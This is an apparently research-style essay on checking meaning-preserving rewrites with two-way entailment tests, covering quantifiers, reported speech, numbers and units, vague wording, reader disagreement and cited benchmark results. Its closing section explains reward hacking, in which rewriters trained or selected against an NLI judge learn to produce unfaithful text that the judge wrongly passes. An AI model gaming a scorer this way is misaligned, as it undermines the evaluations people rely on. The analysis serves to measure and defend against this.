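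Models scored much lower on GQNLI, a test set built to be difficult. Cui and colleagues wrote 100 pairs on which a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI was wrong or unsure, then made 200 more by changing words other than quantifiers. The three labels were equally common, so guessing would score 33%. The best model they tried, a version of DeBERTa, scored 48%. When a hypothesis contained both a quantifier and a negation, most of the models scored 0% on at least one type of quantifier.

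The researchers selected pairs for difficulty and based the whole set on 30 premises, so the 48% does not estimate how often a model would misjudge ordinary rewrites. In one pair about the colours of children's tops, a DeBERTa model gave the correct label until the researchers replaced "red" with "beige" and "green" with "cyan". These changes do not affect the proportions, so the model's correct answer had apparently depended on something other than the quantifiers. Numerals also act as quantifiers, and they bring further difficulties.

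All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results may be a poor guide to the best language models of 2026. But the results remain relevant to many two-way tests, which still use NLI models of the same families.

### Reported speech and unrealised events

Verbs can change whether a text presents something as a fact. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) adopts an earlier account in which verbs such as "say", "know" and "want" mark an event as a fact, as something that did not happen or as a possibility. "Say" and "know" also introduce a source for the claim other than the author. In "The auditor said that the committee had wasted the money", the author claims only that the auditor said this.

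NLI models can miss this distinction. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two language models extract statements from 30 short texts and asked people to classify each statement as factual, deducible or wrong. They then ran a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, with the text as premise and the statement as hypothesis. It labelled 85% to 97% of the factual statements as entailed, depending on the collection of texts and the language model. It also labelled 0% to 86% of the statements that people considered wrong as entailed, though this range comes from few examples because people judged only a small share of statements wrong.

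De Santis and colleagues examined the mistakes by hand. In one text, Robin knew Kai wanted her to like an outfit, so she said she loved it. The NLI model gave a high entailment probability to the statement that Robin loves the outfit. It also inferred that a girl steals from the sentence "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing", and that a man experienced cold weather on his trip because he "anticipated cold weather". The language models that extracted the statements had also treated the accusation as a fact, so replacing the NLI model with a prompted judge may not help. The study gives no separate error rate for reported speech.

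The backward direction catches some of these errors. If a rewriter reduces "The auditor said that the committee had wasted the money" to "The committee had wasted the money", the rewrite no longer mentions the auditor, so it does not entail the source. But the backward direction does hold if the rewrite is "The auditor revealed that the committee had wasted the money", because anyone who reveals something in words has also said it. "Revealed" also implies that the accusation is true, which "said" does not, and only the forward direction can catch this change. A model that treats what the auditor said as fact would pass this rewrite in both directions. The same could happen if "The committee expected to return the money in March" became "As expected, the committee returned the money in March".

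Confusing a report with an assertion can also cause false rejections. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) concerns teams of AI agents. When an agent reported a teammate's mistaken claim, an automatic judge counted the mistake as the agent's own. A rewrite that accurately quotes a false statement could fail for the same reason if the judge compares the quoted words with the facts in the source.

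A program could instead record who makes each claim, and whether they present it as fact, before comparing the texts. FactBank, a collection of annotated news events, contains such labels. But the paper on teammate errors cites a recent finding that language models do poorly at reproducing these labels. De Santis and colleagues also found that several models were only about 65% accurate at deciding whether a text asserted an embedded statement. Until models improve, any rewrite that changes or removes a verb of saying, expecting or wanting is worth checking by hand.

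### Translating both texts into logic

Logical formulas make scope explicit, so one remedy is to translate both texts into logic and use a theorem prover to check whether each entails the other. The proof is reliable once the formulas are fixed. For the committee sentence, a translator would have to choose between the "not all" and "none" formulas, and a user could see which it chose. If it chose "not all", a program could also produce a counterexample to the forward direction of rewrite B, such as a committee that approved nine of the twelve grants. An NLI model's probabilities don't show which reading the model used or why an entailment fails.

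The translation can be wrong, and in practice this is the main difficulty. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested a system that parses each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, then converts the graph into a formula built from short statements such as "dog chase cat". A neural model links statements in the premise to statements in the hypothesis. A solver then adds these links to the premise. The label is entailment if the solver finds that the hypothesis cannot be false, and contradiction if it finds that the hypothesis cannot be true. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of a small neural model that reads both sentences directly.

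| Test set | Neural model alone | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.2% | 78.2% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 79.1% | 61.4% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 80.3% | 62.0% |
| SICK | 87.1% | 84.2% |

The logical system did worse on every set, especially on MultiNLI's more varied prose. Feng and Bikakis examined 2,000 of its errors and found that the formulas had omitted or distorted some of the meaning in 66.2% of them, and in 87% to 89% of those from the two MultiNLI sets. They did not establish that the faulty formula caused the wrong label in each case.

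One of their own examples shows how a distortion can arise. The system represents "No cute dog chases a cat" as

¬("dog chase cat" ∧ "cute dog").

If the two statements mean that some dog is chasing a cat and that some dog is cute, this formula is false whenever a cute dog sleeps while a different dog chases a cat, but the English sentence is still true. The formula doesn't specify that both descriptions apply to the same dog. A logic with quantifiers can express this, but it gives the translator more chances to make a mistake.

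The system's links also cannot handle some downward contexts. Let *s* stand for "animal chase cat" and *t* for "dog chase cat". Suppose the premise is "No animal chased a cat" (¬*s*) and the hypothesis is "No dog chased a cat" (¬*t*). Deriving ¬*t* from ¬*s* requires the link *t* → *s*, which holds because a dog is an animal. But the system can only add links from the premise to the hypothesis, namely *s* → *t* or ¬(*s* ∧ *t*). With either of these, *t* can still be true when *s* is false, so the solver returns neutral for a valid inference. Feng and Bikakis list this among the system's limitations.

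When checking a rewrite, the most dangerous translation errors affect both texts in the same way. If a translator reduced both "Not all twelve grants were approved" and "None of the twelve grants was approved" to "not (the committee approved the grants)", the prover would correctly find the formulas equivalent, and the rewrite would pass. The proof shows only that the formulas are equivalent, so someone still has to compare them with the sentences. That may be worthwhile for a contract clause whose meaning depends on "not", "all" or "unless". For ordinary prose, the direct neural model is more accurate on the evidence so far, and a person can check the few sentences that combine a negation with a quantifier.

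## Numbers, units and vague words

Under the guidelines for the 2009 entailment competition, "Yesterday 30 people were killed in a train accident near London" does not entail "27 people died in a train accident". Korman and colleagues suggest that this is because the second sentence is taken to mean that only 27 died. That is the ordinary reading, but logically, if 30 people died, then 27 did. Anyone who checks the numbers in a rewrite therefore first has to decide whether "27" means exactly 27 or at least 27.

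### "At least" and "exactly"

A bare number has two common readings. If *N* is the number of people who died, "27 people died" can mean *N* ≥ 27 ("at least") or *N* = 27 ("exactly"). The table gives the correct label in each direction when both sentences have the same reading.

| Reading | "30 died" as premise, "27 died" as hypothesis | "27 died" as premise, "30 died" as hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
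| At least | Entailment | Neutral |
| Exactly | Contradiction | Contradiction |

A strict two-way test rejects a change from 30 deaths to 27, whether the numbers are read as "exactly" or "at least". A program that checked only whether the source entails the rewrite would accept the change on the "at least" reading, because if at least 30 people died, then at least 27 did.

Whether a number is read as "at least" or "exactly" affects the two-way verdict when a rewriter adds a qualifier. Suppose "Thirty people died" becomes "At least thirty people died". On the "at least" reading of the source, the two sentences are equivalent. On the "exactly" reading, the rewrite drops the upper limit and no longer entails the source, so the backward direction fails. Most readers would notice this loss, because "at least thirty" suggests that the toll may rise.

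The surrounding words help determine how a number is read. According to *TabVer* (2024), a method for checking claims against tables, numbers usually mean "exactly" in upward contexts and "at least" in downward ones. "The team scored two goals" therefore normally excludes five goals. But the words after "every" are a downward context, so an applicant with three references would expect an interview under the rule "Every applicant with two references will get an interview." If a rewriter changed "two" to "exactly two", the rule would no longer cover that applicant, so the rewrite would not entail the source, although the source would still entail the rewrite.

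NLI models may not follow either reading. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested a BERT model trained on MultiNLI with template sentences that contrasted 2 with 3 and 10 with 100. A model that used the "at least" reading would infer "two" from "three", while one that used the "exactly" reading would label the pair a contradiction. The BERT model did neither consistently, although it made almost no mistakes on the plain contradictions in the same test.

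The model also almost never predicted that "Both flowers that bloomed died" entails "There are exactly two flowers that bloomed." Jeretič and colleagues suspect that the word "exactly" was part of the cause, because MultiNLI workers may have used it unusually often in neutral hypotheses. A model that associates "exactly" with the neutral label would label the forward direction of rewrite D correctly, since "about half" does not entail "exactly half", but it might also reject a faithful rewrite that used "exactly" only for emphasis.

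### Rounding, units, percentages and dates

A numerical claim can be treated as the set of values that would make it true. One claim entails another if every value in the first set is also in the second. "The repair cost 1,025 dollars" is true for one value, and "The repair cost about 1,000 dollars" is true for a range around 1,000. If the range includes 1,025, the exact claim entails the rounded one. The rounded claim does not entail the exact one, because a reader cannot recover the exact cost from it.

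Choosing the width of the range is difficult. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019), a set of tests for numerical inference, describes a program that allows 2% on either side of any number marked as approximate. Under that rule, "about 1,000 dollars" covers 980 to 1,020 dollars, which excludes 1,025. But *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), a test of fact-checking by language models, gives the change from "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars" as an example of correct rounding.

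The program also treats "about", "nearly" and "almost" alike. It would represent both "about 50%" and "nearly 50%" as 49% to 51%, although "nearly 50%" means less than 50%. A better rule would place the range for "nearly" and "almost" below the stated number. It would also use wider ranges for rounder numbers, because readers expect "about 1,000" to be less precise than "about 1,025".

Unit conversion usually involves rounding too. Five miles is 8.04672 kilometres, but a sensible rewrite would be "8 km". If "five miles" means anything from 4.5 to 5.5 miles, it covers 7.2 to 8.9 km, while "8 km", rounded to the nearest kilometre, covers 7.5 to 8.5 km. The rewrite is then slightly more precise than the source, so a strict test would reject it in the forward direction. Writing "8.04672 km" would be worse, because it suggests that someone measured the distance to the nearest centimetre. A checker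 should therefore convert the units and allow for the precision of the source's figure.

"The committee approved nine of the twelve grants" entails "The committee approved 75% of the grants," but the reverse holds only if the reader knows that there were twelve grants. Rewriters can also confuse percentage points with percent. If a rate goes from 4% to 5%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 25%. A rewriter who changes "one percentage point" to "1%" has described a rise from 4% to 4.04%.

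Dates often depend on information outside the sentence. In a report published on 10 June, "yesterday" and "on 9 June" are equivalent, but a program can't establish this from the sentence alone. "3/4/2026" can mean 3 April or 4 March, depending on the country. The program should attach the publication date and the document's country to both texts before it compares them.

### Tests of numerical inference

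*EQUATE* contains three sets of sentence pairs from real texts and two sets generated by programs. Ravichander and colleagues used it to test nine published NLI models trained on MultiNLI. They also tested their own program, Q-REAS, which compares quantities by rule. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Q-REAS and two of the strongest neural models (GPT is OpenAI's first GPT model).

| Source of pairs | Always choosing the commonest label | GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
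|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier entailment competitions | 57.8 | 68.1 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| News summaries | 50.7 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| Economics headlines on Reddit | 58.4 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| Generated comparisons, such as "less than 700" | 33.3 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
| Generated arithmetic | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 71.5 |

Q-REAS extracts each quantity with its unit, stores it as a range, and looks for an equation that produces each number in the hypothesis. For example, it can use subtraction to derive "I have two apples" from "I had 3 apples but gave one to my brother". It predicts entailment only if it can justify every number in the hypothesis. This makes it better at arithmetic than the neural models but poor at language. It can match the "two people" injured in an attack with the "two people" who carried it out.

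Ravichander and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to checking a rewrite. They took entailed pairs from the news set and changed a number in the hypothesis, so that a crash that killed 79 people now killed 80. GPT's accuracy fell from 72.04% on the original pairs to 51.18% on the 218 changed ones. The correct label for the changed pairs was contradiction, which assumes the "exactly" reading.

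GPT answered "neutral" in 42.7% of its errors on the changed pairs, and a two-way test would still reject those pairs. The remaining errors must have been "entailment", so GPT accepted about 28% of the changed numbers (0.488 × 0.573). These results date from 2019 and are weak evidence about current language models, but small NLI models used in two-way tests may still have the same weakness.

Aarnes and Setty tested more recent models on claims from fact-checking sites. Each model read a claim with its evidence and judged whether the claim was true. Aarnes and Setty altered the numbers in true claims. Some changes kept the claim true, such as from "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent", and others made it false, such as from "25 percent" to "between 30 and 40 percent". The table shows how often five models answered correctly without seeing any solved examples.

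| Model | Original true claims accepted | Correct rounding accepted | Correct range accepted | Wrong rounding rejected | Wrong range rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 75% | 73% | 94% | 92% |
| o3 | 76% | 75% | 78% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 86% | 79% | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 69% | 55% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 83% | 61% | 44% | 95% | 93% |

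The models caught most wrong numbers, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also rejected many correct approximations. GPT-5 and o3 handled approximations about as well as the original claims, so their failures on the original claims must have other causes, such as difficulty finding the relevant part of the evidence. Small differences in the table mean little, because only some of the original claims had numbers that Aarnes and Setty could round or replace with a range.

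Wrong numbers were harder to catch when they were spelled out. GPT-4o rejected 91% of claims in which a random number of the same length replaced the original digits, but only 73% of those in which the wrong number was written in words. GPT-5 rejected 89% and 86%, respectively.

Showing a model examples of altered numbers made it stricter in general. With these examples, Qwen3-32B with reasoning rejected 95% of wrong roundings, up from 89%, but accepted only 62% of correct ones, down from 79%. A developer who adds such examples to a judge's prompt should therefore measure both kinds of error.

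Fact-checking needs only the forward direction, because the evidence just has to support the claim. A correct two-way test should reject these roundings and ranges, since they lose the exact figure. If the user accepts that loss, the program needs a separate rule that permits rounding.

Writing a quantity in a different notation keeps its meaning but can still affect a model's answers. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 short problems and restated the quantities in equivalent forms, such as 0.5 as 1/2 or 2 m as 200 cm. Five open-weight systems answered 97% to nearly 100% of the original problems correctly. Spelling out digits made almost no difference. Replacing decimals with fractions lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points for the three Qwen3.5 systems and by 9 points for Mistral Small 4, but not for GPT-OSS-20B.

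Accuracy fell most after unit conversion. Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of the relevant problems in their original units and 69.9% after conversion. Of its wrong answers, 265 differed from the right one by an exact power of ten. The other four systems lost less than three percentage points. Most of Mistral's errors came from two types of problem, and Atta-Duncan had turned off its reasoning mode, so the result may not extend to other tasks or settings. It is still a reason to convert units with ordinary code instead of a language model.

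Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, investigated why models make mistakes with units. They asked small and medium-sized open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For quantities with numerals *r*₁ and *r*₂ and unit sizes *s*₁ and *s*₂, they measured the gap as

margin = log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂,

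which is zero when the quantities are equal. For 110 cm and 1.2 m it is about −0.04. Accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and fell sharply as it approached zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other. For metric lengths with margins between −0.2 and 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences. Two crude cues, which side had the larger numeral and which had the larger unit, explained 76%. The model therefore seems to weigh these cues against each other instead of converting both lengths to one unit. When a rewrite converts a quantity faithfully, the margin is at or near zero, where this method is least reliable. However, the model was asked which quantity was larger, and a model might do better when asked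 whether two quantities are equal.

Models can also read numbers too literally. In an experiment from *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a man tells a friend that a laptop he bought cost $51. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments that compares people with models, repeats the experiment. People gave a price of exactly $51 a probability of only about 19% and spread the rest over prices from $50 to $1,001. Gemini gave $51 a probability of 100%, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80%. Claude Opus gave it 90% to 95% in half of its runs and gave every price the same probability in the other half.

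*CogGym* attributes the human answers to people treating the number as imprecise. That would explain $50 but not $500, and people may instead have doubted that a laptop could cost so little. Tsvilodub and colleagues argue that models contain information about which prices are plausible but do not use it in reasoning as people do. A model that interprets numbers literally may not accept "$50" as a casual version of "$51", though many readers would.

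### Matching numbers, dates and names directly

A program can also check numbers, dates and names without an NLI model, by extracting them from both texts and comparing them. This seems promising because rewriters often get these details wrong. In *Studying the role of named entities for content preservation* (2022), Babakov, Dale and colleagues used a style-transfer model to make requests about flights, hotels and payments less formal. They examined 400 rewrites that annotators had not judged equivalent to their sources, and the vast majority had lost or altered a name, time or other specific detail. In one, "one thousand two hundred and forty dollars" became "one thousand and forty bucks".

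But a simple matching score was almost useless as a general measure of content. Babakov and colleagues divided the number of details that the two texts shared by the number of different details in both. Over 10,287 pairs, the rank correlation between this score and human ratings was only 0.06. They then combined it with existing measures using

combined score = (1 − *p*) × existing score + *p* × matching score,

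where *p* is the proportion of words in the two texts that belong to names, dates or similar details. This raised the correlation for METEOR, which compares shared words, from 0.10 to 0.25. It left BLEURT, the best measure they tried, at 0.56.

A mismatch can still be informative when the correlation is low. The score cannot separate good rewrites from bad ones when a text has no names or numbers, and it counts a harmless abbreviation as a loss. It also misses errors that leave every name and number in place. One rewriter turned "I will arrive next Thursday and depart on the 14th of March" into "I will arrive on the 14th of March next Thursday", which keeps both dates but omits the departure.

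Exact matching rejects correct rewrites that express a detail in a different form, such as "a dozen" for "12" or "a fortnight" for "two weeks". Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*, reduce this problem by converting details to a standard form before comparing them. Their rules treat "fourteen" and "14" as the same number, and "9am" and "nine in the morning" as the same time. A detail that still has no exact match gets partial credit for the characters it shares with the closest phrase in the rewrite.

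Partial credit is reasonable for a misspelled name but risky for a number, because "14 March" and "15 March" are different dates that share nearly all their characters. A number should either match after conversion or count as a mismatch.

No list of rules will cover every equivalent form. A rewriter may replace three names with "three people" or, if every lamb is either black or white, work out from "6,048 lambs, of which 193 are white" that 5,855 are black. Some apparent errors may also come from the program that reads the numbers. Most of the apparent failures on scientific notation in Atta-Duncan's experiment occurred because the answer checker could not read numbers written in the form 8.23 × 10³. Many of these answers were right once Atta-Duncan converted them to a form the checker could read.

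The 2023 study also shows why matching cannot replace an entailment test. A "rewrite" containing only the source's important details, separated by commas, scored a perfect 1.00 for keeping them but 0.21 on the Mutual Implication Score, the trained measure that combines both directions of entailment. Babakov and colleagues multiplied these two scores by scores for style and fluency, so a rewrite had to do reasonably well on all four.

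The matching score is the share of the source's details that appear in the rewrite, so it detects only omissions. A program should also look for each of the rewrite's numbers, dates and names in the source, which would expose an invented figure. It seems best to treat a mismatch in either direction as a reason to look again and not as a final verdict, since a program may fail to match "a dozen" with "12" when a person can see at once that they are equal. These checks are useful because a two-way entailment test may miss a change from 1,240 to 1,040.

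### Vague words and chains of small changes

Rewrite D, which changes "about half of the money" to "exactly half", fails only in the forward direction. "Exactly half" allows only 50%, which lies inside the range for "about half", perhaps 45% to 55%.

The limits of 45% and 55% are illustrative, because "about half" has no precise limits. Someone who accepts 45% as about half would find it odd to reject 44.9%, but repeating that reasoning eventually means accepting 10%. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because a heap of sand seems to remain a heap after losing a single grain.

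Vague words make strict equivalence nearly impossible. "About half" and "roughly half" probably don't cover the same values for every reader, but a test that rejected one as a rewrite of the other would be useless. A practical test has to tolerate small differences, which can add up over repeated rewrites.

Suppose a source reports that "about 50% of the money" came back, and a series of rewriters each work from the previous version. The table gives the figure a reader might picture for each wording, though these figures are invented. The test accepts two wordings if their figures are no more than five percentage points apart.

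| Wording | Figure pictured | Gap from previous version | Gap from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "about 50%" (source) | 50% | – | – |
| "roughly half" | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| "nearly half" | 46% | 4 | 4 |
| "a large minority" | 42% | 4 | 8 |
| "well over a third" | 38% | 4 | 12 |
| "about a third" | 33% | 5 | 17 |

Each version passes a comparison with the one before it, but the last describes a third of the money instead of half. Comparing each version with the source would have caught the change at "a large minority". In general, if a test allows a difference of up to *t*, then *n* rewrites that each pass against the previous version can move the figure by up to *n* × *t*. If each rewrite passes against the source, the figure can't move by more than *t* in total.

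Changes in opposite directions only partly cancel out. If each rewriter moved the figure by three points, up or down at random, the typical distance from the source after 16 rewrites would be about 12 points (3 × √16). A consistent habit, such as always choosing a more cautious word, would move it faster.

A careful reader could object to some of the steps. The step from "about half" to "nearly half" fails in the forward direction, because 52% is about half but not nearly half. The next step, to "a large minority", fails in the backward direction, because 35% could be a large minority but is not nearly half. A perfect model that applied the strict rule would stop the series at "nearly half". A real model may give both pairs high entailment probabilities, since the wordings are close and people often use them for the same figure.

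Readers of this series can follow every step, unlike readers of the 100-step proof, and they don't mind a small change. Better reasoning would not solve the problem, so a program still has to compare every version with the source. Comparing neighbouring versions can then show where the meaning began to drift.

### When readers disagree

Comparing every version with the source limits the total change, but readers still disagree about how much change is acceptable. One may accept "nearly half" as a rewrite of "about half", while another objects that "nearly half" rules out more than half.

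People also disagree about details that look precise. One of the rewrites in the 2022 study of names and dates replaced the airport code "LAX" with "Los Angeles" and dropped the words "on any airline". Two of three annotators thought the meaning was the same or nearly so, and the third saw a significant difference. In *EQUATE*'s news set, individual crowd workers agreed with experts on 75.8% of a sample of 100 pairs, and the majority vote of five workers matched the experts on 85%.

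Two studies collected enough labels for each pair to separate real disagreement from carelessness. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people to rate how likely each hypothesis was, given its premise. For some pairs, the ratings clustered around two different answers. The disagreements persisted with more ratings or more context, which suggests they were not only random mistakes. The uncertainty in NLI models' outputs did not reflect these disagreements.

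Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built a larger collection, ChaosNLI, which they describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* It includes 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. The best models were almost always right on pairs where people mostly agreed, but did little better than guessing where people were most divided. The models also failed to reproduce the proportions of people who chose each label.

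Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Seeing the Big through the Small* that language models predict those proportions for a large group of people significantly better when given explanations from a few experts of why they chose their labels. But smaller models trained on these estimates gave inconsistent results, even when the estimates were about equally close to the human proportions. Such predictions therefore need checking against real readers before anyone uses them to accept or reject rewrites.

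A user learns more from a spread of labels than from a single label. If 98 of 100 readers think a source entails its rewrite, the rewrite is probably safe in that direction. If 55 think so and 45 do not, the majority label is still entailment, but almost half the audience may feel misled. The author could then choose clearer wording, such as the exact percentage.

Separate spreads for the two directions do not show how many readers accept the rewrite as a whole. Suppose 70% accept the forward direction and 70% accept the backward direction. If the same people accept both, 70% think the texts are equivalent, but if no reader rejects both, only 40% do. To find out how many accept both, researchers need to ask the same readers about both directions and keep each person's answers together.

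A spread is also misleading when the question has a correct answer. A rewrite that calls a rise from 4% to 5% a rise of 1% is wrong even if 40% of readers accept it. It is better to calculate a single answer for arithmetic, unit conversions and dates, and to use a spread for words such as "nearly", "most" and "a large minority", whose boundaries depend on how people use them. The user has to choose how many objections to tolerate, and a contract justifies tolerating far fewer than a newsletter does.

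## Training or selecting a rewriter against the test

The error rates in earlier sections mostly come from rewrites that nobody had chosen for passing the two-way test. Those rates can rise sharply when a program generates many candidates and keeps the best one that passes, or when a developer trains the rewriter to produce text that passes. Both procedures favour rewrites that the NLI model wrongly passes.

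A rewriter can always pass by copying its source, so developers need to combine the test with a score for style. For example, they can keep the candidate with the highest style score among those that pass. This removes the advantage of copying, but it can favour unfaithful candidates. Suppose a user wants a blunter version of the committee sentence. Rewrite B ("None of the twelve grants was approved") is blunter than the faithful rewrite A ("Not all twelve grants were approved"), so B would probably get the higher style score and be chosen unless the NLI model rejects it.

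### How selection multiplies errors

If the test wrongly accepts a share *e* of unfaithful candidates, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* unfaithful candidates passes is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The table shows the result for an error rate of 2%.

| Unfaithful candidates | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

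These candidate counts are realistic. *Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting* (2024) gave each method 25 attempts to paraphrase a review to a specified sentiment and complexity while preserving its content.

For an NLI model of given accuracy, how often the program chooses an unfaithful rewrite depends on the candidates' style scores. Suppose that 25 of 50 candidates are faithful, and that the test accepts 90% of those and 2% of the others. On average, 22.5 faithful candidates and 0.5 unfaithful ones pass. If the program picked one of these at random, it would choose an unfaithful rewrite about 2% of the time. But if unfaithful candidates always had higher style scores, the program would choose one whenever any passed, which would happen 40% of the time.

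In practice, errors are correlated because candidates for the same source resemble one another. The 2% average might come from a 20% error rate on one source in ten and no errors on the others. With fifty unfaithful candidates per source, the test would then almost certainly accept at least one for each source in the first group and none for the rest, so only about 10% of sources would have a wrong acceptance.

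Training can do more damage than selection because it changes what the rewriter produces. In reinforcement learning, a scoring program assigns a reward to each text the rewriter generates, and the training program adjusts the rewriter's weights to make highly rewarded texts more probable. If one kind of unfaithful rewrite earns a high reward, the rewriter produces it more often. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises because of errors or gaps in the scoring rather than the improvement it was meant to measure.

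### Shortcuts in older NLI models

Reward hacking is easier when the scoring program makes the same mistake repeatedly. Several studies from 2018 and 2019 found such mistakes in NLI models and traced many of them to the training data.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to predict NLI labels from the hypothesis alone. It was right for 67% of SNLI pairs and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI pairs, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to word them differently for each label. They often used vaguer words such as "animal" or "at least" for entailment, added a purpose or a descriptive detail for neutral, and added a negation for contradiction. NLI models given both sentences also seemed to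 use these cues. The best of the three tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

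Another shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests for this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer half the time. Four models trained on MultiNLI scored below 10% on most of the pairs where the shortcut fails, although guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% when the only change was swapping subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". On a sample of HANS, linguists scored 97% and crowd workers 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the correct answer was entailment.

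Training on MultiNLI does little to stop a model from learning this shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it.

The backward run catches some of these mistakes. A model that relies on word overlap might accept "The artist slept" as a consequence of "If the artist slept, the actor ran" but reject the reverse, because the longer sentence contains words that the shorter one lacks. The backward run doesn't catch swapped subjects and objects, because the two sentences contain the same words.

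Irrelevant text can also change a model's label. For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) appended short statements that are always true, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The accuracy of the model that did best on the original MultiNLI pairs fell from 74.2% to 47.2% when a statement was added to the end of the hypothesis, to 39.5% when the statement contained a negation, and to 48.2% when a statement was repeated five times in the premise. These figures count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so they don't show how often added text would get a bad rewrite accepted.

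### Do current models still use shortcuts?

Small NLI models of the kind that many two-way tests use still rely on word overlap after ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), a newly trained BERT model scored between 1% and 10% on the three groups of HANS pairs where this shortcut fails. The training method with the best overall HANS accuracy raised these scores to between 19% and 55%. Another method did better on one group but made BERT reject many valid entailments.

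The evidence on large language models is more encouraging. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed words from NLI pairs and measured how much of each model's performance survived. They computed

share kept = (accuracy after removal − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance).

A model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, where guessing scores 33%, would keep about 65% of its margin over guessing. When all nouns were removed, the models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their margin on MultiNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool NLI models.

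Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested eight language models on new pairs, since the models might have seen MultiNLI during training. Of these pairs, 168 were in MultiNLI's style and 148 were written to avoid its best-known cues. With nouns removed from the pairs, every model kept more of its performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the cue-avoiding ones. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed cues such as "not", all seven models tested did better on the cue-avoiding pairs. With no words removed, however, the eight models scored 93% to 98% on the cue-avoiding pairs.

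These models can therefore use the cues but usually don't depend on them. A judge is given complete sentences, so the result for intact pairs is more relevant to checking rewrites. But the new pairs were fairly easy, and a rewriter optimised against the test could favour the rare cases where a cue outweighs the meaning, which the study did not search for.

NLI training data still contains the cues when language models write it instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict the labels of model-written examples from the hypothesis alone.

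### Entailment as a reward for summaries

Entailment rewards appeared in summarisation first. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes a 2018 system that used a summary's entailment score in training. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence because it also includes human ratings of the results.

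They trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward for each summary was

(1 − *α*) log *P*(entailment) + *α* log (*P*₀ ÷ *P*).

*P*(entailment) is the NLI model's probability that the article entails the summary. *P*₀ is the probability that the original summariser would write that summary, and *P* is the same probability under the summariser being trained. The second term, called a KL penalty, discourages the summariser from moving far from the original. A larger *α* strengthens the penalty.

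Roit and colleagues also trained a summariser on only the 60% of example summaries that the NLI model accepted as entailed. Three people then rated each system's summaries of 100 articles.

| Training method | Accepted by NLI model | Rated as fully supported | Rated as salient | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64% | 27% | 62% | 21.7 |
| Filtered examples | 75% | 31% | 61% | 20.7 |
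| Entailment reward, stronger limit | 83% | 39% | 71% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weaker limit | 95% | 57% | 78% | 17.7 |

The human ratings have margins of error of about five percentage points, so the filter's effect on support could be chance. The reward with the weaker limit had a clear effect, raising the NLI model's acceptance rate by 31 points and the human rating for support by 29, so most of the gain the NLI model measured was real. Raters also found the resulting summaries more concise.

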